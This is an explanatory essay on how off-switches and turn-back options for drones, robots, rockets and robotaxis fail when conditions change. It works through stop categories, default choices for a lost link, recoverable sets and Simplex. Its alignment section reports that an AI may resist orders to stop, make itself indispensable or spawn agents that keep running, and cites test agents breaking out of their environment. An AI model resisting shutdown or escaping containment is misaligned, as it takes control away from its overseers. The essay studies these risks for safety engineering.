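# Off-switches and turn-back options for autonomous systems, and why they fail when the rules of the environment change

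## What an off-switch and a turn-back option depend on

An off-switch lets a person or a monitor stop an autonomous system. Examples include the red button on a robot arm, a command that halts a software agent, and a relay that cuts the power when a sensor reads too high. A turn-back option is a planned way to abandon a task and reach a state that the designers believe is safe. A drone that flies home when its radio link drops has one, and so does a computer operator who can restore yesterday's version of a program after a bad update. Designers build both because they cannot foresee everything an autonomous system will meet. But both depend on facts about the system's surroundings that can change after the designers finish their work.

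If something goes wrong while a delivery drone is flying across a town, its operator can cut the motors, land it on the spot, let it hover or send it home. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, lists similar actions in order of increasing severity: hold position, return, land, stop the motors at once and "flight termination", which turns off every controller and sets the outputs to preset values that can, for example, release a parachute. If two faults call for different actions, the autopilot takes the more severe one. A more severe action is not necessarily safer, because cutting the motors, the most complete off-switch of the operator's four options, makes the drone fall even if it is over a busy street.

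A safe state is one in which the system can remain without causing serious harm, under stated conditions. A drone on the ground is in a safe state in an empty field but not on a motorway, and hovering is only a temporary option because the battery runs down. A workshop report from a NATO research group, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), considered the options for a software agent that has failed to reach an acceptable decision: do nothing, act on less confidence than usual, terminate, return home, or self-destruct. It found no single action that suits every case, so the operators must load the choice before they deploy the agent. Operators therefore choose for the conditions they expect. The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, complains that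 such rules rarely specify what counts as one.

The point of no return is the last moment when the system can still reach the safe state. For the drone's battery, it comes when the remaining flight time equals the time needed to fly home. Researchers who study learning robots express the same idea as a set of states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) works out which states lead back to a given safe set in one step, then in two, and so on, passing only through safe states. Any state outside the resulting set is past the point of no return. Many learning algorithms skip this calculation because they assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that most physical systems would break before the program had explored much. What counts as irreversible also depends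 on the system's abilities. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of someone who has dropped a glass and has only some glue to mend it with.

An unsafe goal is one that would cause serious harm if pursued under the actual conditions, such as delivering to a yard where children have begun to play. A binary decision is a rule for choosing whether to continue or stop when a goal may be unsafe. In *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025), which also uses a drone as its example, the operator makes this choice at each new sensor reading, either aborting the mission and starting a rescue procedure or continuing until the next reading. The drone can also fail during the rescue, so stopping carries its own risk. The rule determines only whether to stop, not which of the four ways of stopping to use.

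### The rules of the environment

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, has a compact vocabulary for describing change. An agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the drone's flight software. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what happens, say a small plus for a delivered parcel and a large minus for a crash. The rules of the environment are what follows from each action in each situation. They include physics, but also other actors, the actions on offer and the cost of each outcome. At their core is the transition rule:

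P(next state | state, action)

The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the agent's action. For example, a drone might be three kilometres out with 40 per cent of its battery left when it takes the action "fly home". To use invented figures, the rule in calm air might give a probability of 0.99 that the drone arrives and 0.01 that its battery runs out over the rooftops. In a strong headwind, those probabilities might be 0.70 and 0.30. If the engineers tuned the software in calm air, it will keep choosing actions as though the probability of arriving were still 0.99.

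Textbook reinforcement learning theory assumes that the rules of the environment don't change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists the key assumptions: the agent observes the complete state, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the environment is "stationary", meaning that the transition rule and the rewards stay the same over time. Whether an environment is stationary depends partly on what the state includes. If the designer includes wind speed, the transition rule already covers a headwind, but if the designer leaves it out, the same headwind appears as a change in the rule. A change in the rules is therefore often a change in something left out of the model, and no designer can include everything.

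To describe an environment that does change, *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) uses a sequence of decision problems, one for each moment t:

M_t = ⟨S, A_t, P_t, R_t, γ⟩

Here S is the set of states, A_t is the set of actions available at time t, P_t is the transition rule, R_t is the reward, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The parts with a subscript t may change over time.

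### Four kinds of change

An off-switch or turn-back option most obviously depends on physical behaviour. If cold weather weakens the battery, a rotor chips or the wind picks up, a return flight that worked last week can fall short. In the notation, P_t has changed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of such changes, observes that the agent's experience of what its actions lead to then misleads its planning.

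A change in how bad each outcome is (R_t) is harder to spot. For example, the park that the operator picked for emergency landings may be empty on Monday and hold a fair on Saturday. The drone flies and lands the same way on both days, but on Saturday it lands on people. Testing the landing routine alone would not reveal this.

The available actions (A_t) can change too. A city might close an air corridor, or a software update might prevent the drone from landing anywhere except on registered pads. Worse, a command, including an order to stop, can keep its name but change its effect. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* singles this out as a particular difficulty for sequence models, which include language models, because the same symbol may stand for a different intervention once the interface has changed.

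Last, there is the matter of who else is acting. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the point that when other agents change their policies, the transition rule that any one agent faces can change even though the environment itself has not. The algebra is short. Write b for whatever the others do. Then

P(next state | state, action) = Σ_b P(next state | state, action, b) × π_others(b | state)

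The sum runs over everything the others might do. The first factor describes the physics, and the second is the others' policy. If a rival firm reroutes its fleet across the drone's way home, only the second factor changes, but this also changes the left-hand side. The drone is now less likely to get home, even though its engineers would find nothing wrong with it.

SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on how AI systems cope with novelty, used a finer division of eight categories. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) lists them as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) replaces environments with "rules", meaning global constraints that affect every entity. Some changes fit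 several of the eight categories, and the four kinds here also overlap, as when the fair in the park brings both new actors and new costs. For judging a stop, the *Framework* paper's definition of novelty is more useful than its categories. It defines novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has seen, whereas some theories define it by what an agent has experienced so far. Under the paper's definition, an environment can change while the agent's possible observations stay the same, so the landing site may be unusable before any sensor registers it.

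The agent can also cause the change itself. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and colleagues (2022) give the example of a driverless car that changes how pedestrians and other cars behave, so the streets differ from the ones its designers had in mind. They therefore treat the transition rule and the rewards as functions of the policy in use. The delivery drone could have a similar effect on a small scale. If it comes to one street every evening, children may learn to wait in the yard where it lands. Retraining on the new behaviour only partly helps, since the new policy shifts behaviour again. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods retrain repeatedly to find a policy that is stable in the environment it produces, which need not be the best policy available. Engineers who test a stop before deployment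 face the same problem, because the environment has not yet adjusted to the system.

### Five conditions every stop needs

Whether the operator cuts the motors or calls the drone home, the stop works only if all of the following hold.

1. The order arrives. A jammer near the route can cut the radio link that carried the order in every test.
2. It comes in time. A headwind brings the point of no return forward, so that an order which used to be early enough is now late.
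3. A path to the safe state exists. A closed air corridor or another firm's fleet can block the only way home.
4. That state is still safe. A crowd can gather on the landing field after the operator has chosen it.
5. The system does not prevent the stop. If an update gives the flight software control over its own radio settings, blocking the order may become the action that scores best.

The stop fails if any one of the five conditions fails. If each condition held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the stop would work about 77 per cent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). In practice the conditions do not fail independently. One storm can weaken the radio link, drain the battery and flood the landing field, and engineers who vary one condition at a time in their tests will never see that case.

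Part of the first condition is that a person or monitor gives the order. Perez recounts an accident at a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026, when an escalator caught a man's clothing and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. Perez's hypothetical cases concern other conditions on the list. In one, a software agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations, so any order to stop comes too late. In another, an agent has diverted a country's electricity away from its desalination plants. "Off" is not a safe state in this case, because halting the agent leaves the plants down for days and the country has no other source of drinking water.

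Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalize some of these conditions. They model a single order H, where H = 0 means "shut down", separately from the shutdown itself, S = 0. They call an agent obedient if it always shuts down when someone sets the order to "shut down" from outside, written P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Separating the order from the shutdown is useful because obedience can fail in two ways. An agent may disregard the order, or it may be unable to comply, for instance because it has created other agents that keep running. Obedience therefore covers much of conditions 1, 3 and 5. For condition 4 they add caution, which requires that the expected value to the human of a shutdown, E[U given S = 0], not be negative. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, leaving a sensible overseer no reason to order a stop. The last requirement, vigilance, is that the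 human orders a shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed looks worse than stopping it.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent which is obedient and cautious and ensures the human is vigilant leaves the human no worse off, in expectation, than under a neutral baseline. The proof takes the model of the world as given, and they say that the property holds only relative to a particular human and interaction. If that model changes, someone has to check the premises again. They account for timing only indirectly, by posing the shutdown problem again at each moment.

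### Why there are two literatures

Safety engineers have worked on the first four conditions for well over a century, on railways, in chemical plants and in aircraft. They could mostly take the fifth for granted because the systems they controlled had no interest in whether they were switched off. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, as Perez puts it, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. When something did work against the switch, people were responsible. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers.

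Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, starts from the possibility that a machine has an interest of its own. A system usually has a better chance of achieving a long-term objective if it keeps running, so a capable enough system may have an incentive to interfere with an order to stop, even if it has no fear of death. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) divides the design problem into three requirements: the agent should shut down safely when someone activates the mechanism, it should neither block nor force that activation, and it should otherwise pursue its objectives effectively. The railway manuals have no equivalent of the requirement not to force activation, because nobody worried that a train would have its own reason to brake.

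How far the worry applies to present systems is disputed. Perez concedes that the laboratory studies show only that resistance is possible, not that it is common. He also argues that such behaviour has occurred outside the laboratory, citing an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that agents will work around a barrier, but it is weaker evidence that they will resist orders to stop, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

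Engineering and alignment models each leave out part of the problem. Engineering models such as *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* cover the length of the rescue and the chance of failing on the way in detail, but they don't account for a drone whose software favours finishing the delivery over turning back. Many alignment models, including that of Benavoli and colleagues, reduce the shutdown to a variable that is either 0 or 1, which omits everything that happens between the order and the machine becoming harmless. As Perez points out, their solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state. Meeting conditions 3 and 4 therefore remains an engineering problem.

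## Choosing the safe state and what happens when no signal arrives

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' manual page *Stop Categories* lists in a table. A category 0 stop removes power at once. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest under control, then removes it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. By analogy, cutting the delivery drone's motors in mid-air is a category 0 stop, landing and then switching off is category 1, and hovering is category 2.

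### When to cut the power

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest things working, since it needs no software or sensors. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the company's arms use it when they exceed a safety limit or when the safety-related parts of the control system develop a fault. A faulty controller may fail to bring an arm gently to a halt. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* adds that a category 0 stop requires a reset afterwards, so the machine can't restart by itself when the power returns.

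But nothing steers the machine while it stops. Each joint of the robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path. Other machines coast, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns workers to stay out of the area until the machine stops. A load that was held up by power may fall. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a similar hazard in its manual on industrial robots. A hydraulic line that bursts or leaks can lose pressure and let an arm drop on a worker.

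Category 1 is the better choice when it matters how the machine moves as it stops, as with an arm carrying hot glass, or when a powered motor can brake the machine faster than friction would. It requires the controller, motors and power supply to keep working until the machine is still. Schneider Electric describes the controlled braking on its equipment as not safety-relevant, so a designer should make sure the power goes off even if the braking fails.

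Category 2 suits short interruptions, such as holding a part in position while a conveyor catches up. Because the power stays on, the motors can support a load and restart immediately, but a fault or a stray command can also move the machine. For emergency stops, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the international standard, lists only categories 0 and 1. The emergency stop must override every other function, but it must not impair devices that release trapped people, since holding a press still does not make someone safe if it has already closed on their hand.

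Even the right category depends on measurements that can go out of date. OSHA's manual sets the boundary of a robot's restricted space by how far the arm can travel after a limiting device acts. With steady braking, that distance is

d = v² / (2a), where a = F / m

Here v is the arm's speed, F the braking force and m the moving mass. In a hypothetical example, an arm moving at 2 metres per second that slows by 4 metres per second every second needs half a metre to stop. If the factory fits a gripper that doubles the moving mass, the same brakes need a full metre. The fence is now too close, even though the stop button and its wiring have not changed. For robots that work beside people and have limits on the force they can exert, OSHA advises users to check periodically that the speed limit and the workpiece have not changed.

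### Shutting down in order

A chemical plant cannot stop all at once. Perez calls its procedure a sequenced shutdown and points out that an abrupt stop can cause the very release that the operators wanted to prevent. Suppose a reaction gives off 500 kilowatts of heat and cooling water carries the same amount away. The vessel holds 10,000 kilograms of liquid, and each kilogram takes 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree. If a master switch cuts everything, including the cooling pumps, the liquid warms at

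500 / (10,000 × 2) = 0.025 degrees per second

That is a rise of 1.5 degrees a minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed for every ten degrees, so the vessel could be producing heat twice as fast in under seven minutes if enough unreacted material remains.

A safer order is to close the feed, keep the cooling and stirring on while the remaining material reacts, lower the pressure, and only then switch off the pumps. If the power fails, a spring can push the feed valve shut and the cooling valve open, but the pumps need backup power. The shutdown also needs trained operators, as Perez notes, and it fails if the event that prompted it has also cut off the cooling water.

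Engineers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a car reaches when it cannot or should not finish its trip. The risk is called minimal because some always remains. If the steering or the main sensors fail, stopping in the lane may be the best choice because it needs little more than brakes, but it leaves the car blocking traffic. Pulling onto the shoulder requires working sensors and a clear shoulder. Driving to a depot takes the car out of traffic, but nearly all of its equipment has to work for the whole journey. The states that are safest to remain in often require the most working equipment to reach, so designers prepare several and choose between them according to the fault.

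### Two defaults for a silent link

A designer also has to decide what the system does when no signal arrives, because silence can mean that all is well or that the link has failed. A continue-by-default system carries on unless it receives a signal to stop, while a stop-by-default system stops unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue.

Older machinery is physically built to stop by default. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so the brakes come on if a hose splits. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop if the power fails. An emergency-stop button usually sits in a circuit that carries current all the time, so the machine stops if someone presses the button, the wire breaks or the power fails.

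Stop-by-default removes the need for an order to arrive, which was the first of the five conditions for a working stop. But it makes the fourth condition, that the safe state is still safe, harder to meet. An operator who orders a drone to land can look through its camera first. A drone that lands whenever its radio link drops could come down anywhere on its route, so landing has to be safe along the whole route.

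A dead man's switch stops a machine when the person in charge stops signalling. A train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and letting go applies the brakes. The switch detects only pressure, so it can miss a driver's collapse. In 2003, a train driver south of Sydney had a fatal heart attack, and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Many trains therefore also sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake if the driver doesn't respond. People who program robots by hand may clench a control in fright instead of releasing it, so the enabling device that OSHA describes has three positions, and the robot stops if the person either lets go or squeezes harder. People can also bypass these switches. Boat drivers are supposed to wear a cord that cuts the engine if they fall overboard, but some attach it to the boat for convenience.

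Heartbeat signals do the same job between machines. A monitor sends a short message at regular intervals, and the system stops after several in a row fail to arrive. Suppose the monitor sends one message per second and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting lost. If a drone stops after one missing message, it will stop needlessly about every 100 seconds. If it waits for three in a row, the chance of losing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million, and a needless stop comes about once in twelve days of continuous flying. But the drone then takes about three seconds to respond to a real loss of signal, and at 20 metres per second it covers 60 metres in that time. Losses also tend to bunch together, so a drone that passes behind a tower for five seconds will lose five messages in a row and stop every time.

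Expiring permissions lengthen the interval to hours or days. An operator might allow a drone to use an air corridor until six o'clock, after which it must land unless it receives a new permission. Short outages then cause no needless stops. But if the link fails just after a renewal, the drone can keep flying for the full term, even if the city closes the corridor in the meantime. The term therefore limits how long the system can run on outdated instructions, provided its clock is right.

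On many spacecraft, each valid command resets a timer. If the timer runs out, the craft tries to restore the link by changing settings, such as switching to a backup receiver, and it may also enter a protective "safe mode". Voyager 2 recovered from a receiver failure this way. Switching off would be a poor default for a craft that no technician can visit.

### Bombers that turned back

In the 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command used stop-by-default for its nuclear bombers and called the procedure "fail-safe". After an initial order, the bombers flew to a fixed point outside Soviet airspace. They could not go further or arm their bombs until a second order confirmed the attack. If that order did not arrive, even because a radio had failed, they turned back. If the crews had been under orders to attack unless recalled, a radio failure could have turned a false alarm into a nuclear war.

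An enemy could also have caused the opposite error by jamming the radio and blocking an attack that the US had really ordered. That risk is a reason to choose the other default, which nuclear planners call "fail-deadly." Under this default, a country retaliates unless it keeps receiving proof that the enemy has not struck first. The choice depends on whether planners fear an accidental war more than a disarming attack.

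The crews needed enough fuel to get home, so they could wait at the turn-back point only for a limited time. The procedure protected against an American radio failure, but the Soviet Union had no way to know that the bombers would turn round and could have treated their approach as an attack. In April 1958 it complained to the UN Security Council about the flights.

### What each default costs

Suppose that 1 drone flight in 1,000 needs a stop and that the radio link is down in 1 flight in 50. For simplicity, suppose also that an outage lasts for the whole flight. Under continue-by-default, the stop fails when both problems occur together:

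P(missed stop) = P(stop needed) × P(link down, given that a stop is needed)

If emergencies and outages are independent, the chance of both on the same flight is 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 1 flight in 50,000. But a storm can both endanger the drone and knock out the link. If half of all emergencies coincide with an outage, the chance becomes 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 flight in 2,000. Stops then fail 25 times as often, even though neither emergencies nor outages have become more common.

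Under stop-by-default, the drone turns back on every flight with an outage, which is 1 flight in 50. Nearly all of these returns are needless. The table gives the numbers per 100,000 flights.

| Per 100,000 flights | Emergencies and outages independent | Half of emergencies coincide with an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that need a stop | 100 | 100 |
| Flights with the link down | 2,000 | 2,000 |
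| Missed stops under continue-by-default | 2 | 50 |
| Needless stops under stop-by-default | 1,998 | 1,950 |
| Needless stops for each missed stop avoided | 999 | 39 |

The last row tells the designer how much worse a missed stop must be than a needless one for stop-by-default to pay off. In general, if q is the chance that a flight with a dead link also needs a stop, stop-by-default is better when

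q × cost of a missed stop > (1 − q) × cost of a needless stop

Here q is 1 in 1,000 if the two problems are independent and 1 in 40 if storms link them. Suppose a missed stop costs $500,000 and a needless one costs $1,000, a ratio of 500. Continue-by-default is then cheaper if the problems are independent, but stop-by-default is cheaper if storms link them. A designer who measures both rates correctly can still pick the wrong default by not checking how often the problems occur together.

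The calculation also assumes that turning back works. In a storm, the drone may face a headwind too strong to fly against. If 1 in 40 of the 2,000 turn-backs caused a crash, there would be 50 crashes, as many as the missed stops that the default avoids. Each stop can also cause more disruption, because a storm may cut the link to every drone at once and send the whole fleet back to a few landing pads.

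### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, failed after two computers with no hardware fault shut themselves down, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The computers belonged to two identical inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One supplied the main computer with data, and the other was on standby. If either unit detected any error, the specification required it to report the failure, save the details and shut down its processor.

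This is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault. If, hypothetically, a fault disabled each unit in 1 flight in 1,000, and the faults were independent, both would fail in only 1 flight in a million. A unit with doubtful data could therefore shut down and let the other take over. But "off" was a safe state only as long as the other unit kept working, and because both ran the same software, the same error could shut down both.

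That software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had taken the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the value well below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the value went over the limit and the standby unit shut down. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later and then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and about two seconds later the rocket began to break up.

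The calculation that failed aligned the unit before lift-off and had no use in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement from Ariane 4. On that rocket, it let the launch team restart the countdown after a late interruption without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, and the team used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would share the same software.

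The engineers had also looked for this type of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because the processor had a workload limit of 80 per cent. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three in range, but on Ariane 5 the horizontal velocity went out of range. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

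The Board blamed the shutdown as well as the conversion. It traced the shutdown to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. The shutdown was permanent because a unit's orientation was too hard to recalculate in flight for it to restart. The Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, which in effect replaces stop-by-default with continue-by-default. But a unit that kept sending data with a broken gyroscope could also mislead the main computer, so the data would need to come with some indication of its reliability.

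The same rocket's self-destruct system did work. It was triggered at an altitude of about 4 kilometres, when the boosters began to separate from the main stage and the links between them broke. Blowing up the rocket was an acceptable way to stop it because the wreckage fell over roughly 12 square kilometres, nearly all of it mangrove swamp or savanna.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure left traffic lights dark across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the failure affected nearly a third of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at the peak and describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

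The cars were programmed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. In some cases, the software also requested confirmation before proceeding, which made stopping the default at those junctions. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the 7,000 crossings do not show how often the system worked smoothly.

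A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 staff each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, they keep up. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. A car that sends a request then waits 15 minutes for an answer, although each request still takes staff half a minute.

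Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and it says they worked in smaller outages. One car waiting briefly at a junction is a nuisance, but many can block a street for everyone, including ambulances. Like Ariane's second inertial unit, the checks were a backup that a single cause could overwhelm or disable.

Once cars have stopped across a city, they may need to start moving again in a particular order. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have to move first. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Perez describes the same problem on railways, where halting one train affects others across the network. Waymo eventually paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots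 in waves.

The company has since begun giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This shifts the default towards continuing and should reduce the number of requests, but it adds the assumption that a dark light in an outage means a four-way stop. During this blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car has to follow the officer instead.

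### What the designer has to write down

The Inquiry Board said that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of the operating limits that result from its design. It also told the Ariane engineers to identify the hidden assumptions in their flight software and to include the trajectory in specifications and test requirements. Designers of a stop need a similar record for each safe state, stating when it is safe and for how long.

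For the inertial units, the record would have listed shutting one down as safe only if the other is working and does not share the fault, and noted that the shutdown lasts for the rest of the flight. For a Waymo car at a dark traffic light, it might list waiting as safe for one minute, provided that few other cars are waiting nearby and staff can answer within that time. Waymo would have to set the actual limits from measurements and revisit them as its fleet grew.

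If a safe state has a time limit, the plan also needs a next step. A drone that has lost its link might hover for two minutes if its battery is above 30 per cent and the wind is below a stated speed, then fly to a particular field if the field is empty. The plan has to end in a state that can last until someone arrives, such as standing on the ground with the motors off. Writing down these conditions also gives the operator a list of what to monitor during the flight. On Ariane 5, a note beside the unprotected conversion that read "safe for Ariane 4 horizontal velocities" would have given the engineers a specific assumption to check against the new trajectory.

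## Finding the last moment at which turning back still works

A landing field is useless to a drone that cannot reach it, even if the field meets every condition in the designer's record. The last moment at which the delivery drone can turn back depends on its airspeed, its battery and the wind.

Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air and has 1,200 seconds of battery. For simplicity, this example leaves out take-off, landing and any reserve. In still air, the drone can fly out for 600 seconds, reaching a point 9,000 metres from base, and use the other 600 seconds to come back.

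A steady wind along the route helps in one direction and hinders in the other. Write v for the airspeed, w for the wind speed, T for the battery time and D for the distance. The drone moves over the ground at v + w with the wind behind it and at v − w against it, so a round trip uses the whole battery when

D / (v + w) + D / (v − w) = T

Solving for D gives the maximum distance:

D = T(v² − w²) / (2v)

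With a wind of 5 metres per second, D is 8,000 metres. The wind's effects on the two legs don't cancel out, because the drone spends longer flying against the wind than with it. D is the same whether the wind is behind the drone or against it on the way out, but the latest time to turn back changes. With a tailwind on the way out, the drone reaches 8,000 metres after 400 seconds, and with a headwind it takes 800. An operator who always turns at half battery would lose the drone in the tailwind, because after 600 seconds it would be 12,000 metres out and need 1,200 seconds to get home, with only 600 seconds of battery left.

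### A headwind that arrives late

The formula works only if the wind stays the same for the whole flight. Suppose the drone flies out for 500 seconds in still air. It is now 7,500 metres away with 700 seconds of battery left. If the air stays still, it needs 500 seconds to get home, which leaves a margin of 200 seconds.

The drone turns round and meets a headwind of 5 metres per second, which cuts its ground speed to 10 metres per second. It now needs 750 seconds to reach base, but the battery runs out after 700 seconds, with 500 metres still to go. The battery, motors and navigation all worked as they should, but the 40 per cent margin on the return time was too small for the headwind.

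To allow for that headwind in advance, the operator needs the time t at which the distance flown equals the distance the drone can cover on the way back:

15t = 10(1,200 − t)

This gives t = 480 seconds and a distance of 7,200 metres, so the drone turned only 20 seconds too late. For other headwinds, the last moment to turn back is T(v − w) / (2v − w). With a headwind of 10 metres per second, the drone must turn by 300 seconds, at 4,500 metres. At 15 metres per second, it can't make progress towards home.

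Such allowances reduce range even on calm days. An operator who plans every flight for a headwind of 10 metres per second gives up half of the drone's still-air range. But waiting to measure the headwind doesn't work here, because the drone meets it only after passing the last point at which it could turn back and still get home.

### From a moment to a set of states

The same calculation works for any position and battery level, which turns a single moment into a set. The recoverable set contains all the states from which a given backup behaviour, here flying straight home, keeps the system safe from then on. If d is the drone's distance from base in metres and b is its remaining battery in seconds, the set in still air is

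d ≤ 15b

In a headwind of 5 metres per second it shrinks to

d ≤ 10b

When the drone turned, d was 7,500 and b was 700. That state is inside the still-air set, whose limit is 10,500 metres, but outside the headwind set, whose limit is 7,000.

A system can also satisfy every safety rule when it is already too late to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent a crash. The paper separates the states that satisfy the safety rules now from the smaller set from which the system can keep satisfying them.

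That smaller set depends on the backup as well as the surroundings. If the drone could also land at a pad halfway along its route, it could safely fly further. The largest set that any permitted behaviour could achieve is called the viability kernel, and a simple backup usually covers only part of it. A drone in the rest of the kernel is past the point of no return for that backup, although a more sophisticated one might still save it.

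### The Simplex architecture

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to use a complicated controller without having to trust it. In the Simplex architecture, a main controller does the job and can be as complicated as its designers like. A simple backup controller does something that engineers can analyse fully, such as flying home. A decision module chooses between them using a switching condition, a test based on the recoverable set. It makes this choice many times a minute, or many times a second on a fast machine.

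1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out the worst state that the system could be in by the next check if it took that action.
3. If that state is inside the recoverable set, the action goes ahead.
4. If it is outside, the backup controller takes over while the system is still inside the set.
5. Once the system is well inside the set again, the main controller can resume.

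The switch has to happen slightly before the boundary, because the system keeps moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) sets this margin by multiplying the fastest possible loss of safety by the time between checks. For the drone, the slack, 10b − d, is how far past its base it could still fly in the headwind. Flying outward in still air uses up 25 metres of slack per second, 15 because the drone gets further away and 10 because the battery drains. If the wind is already pushing the drone along, the loss is 30 metres per second. A module that checks once a second should therefore switch when the slack falls below 30 metres.

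Mehmood and colleagues require a margin several times larger before the main controller takes over again, so that the system doesn't keep switching between controllers. The drone may never reach that margin. When it flies home into the expected headwind, its slack stays the same because the distance home and its remaining range shrink at the same rate. In still air, the slack grows by 5 metres per second.

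Simplex lets engineers verify only the backup controller and the decision module, so they can replace the main controller, even with a neural network, without repeating the safety analysis. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up.

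Auto GCAS deliberately waits until nearly the last moment. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. Annoyance mattered because one pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. But starting so late requires an accurate prediction. If the aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted, or its terrain data are wrong, the error has to be covered by that short margin and whatever buffer the designers added to the terrain.

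### What the guarantee covers

The Simplex guarantee holds for every possible main controller, but not in every environment. If engineers computed the drone's recoverable set for still air, the decision module would work correctly but use the wrong boundary, letting the drone fly on until 600 seconds. The backup controller would then take over as designed and fly the drone into the headwind. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system departs significantly from it.

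Designers can account for some uncertainty in the set by requiring the backup to work in any wind up to a stated limit. The guarantee then holds up to that limit, but the system loses some of its operating range. Someone still has to choose the limit and which disturbances to include.

### Sets computed in advance and sets recomputed in operation

If engineers compute the recoverable set before deployment, the decision module only has to look up whether a state is in it, which is fast and easy to inspect. But the calculation becomes very hard for systems with many variables, and the methods that do work often leave out large areas that are safe. The stored set also does not update when conditions change.

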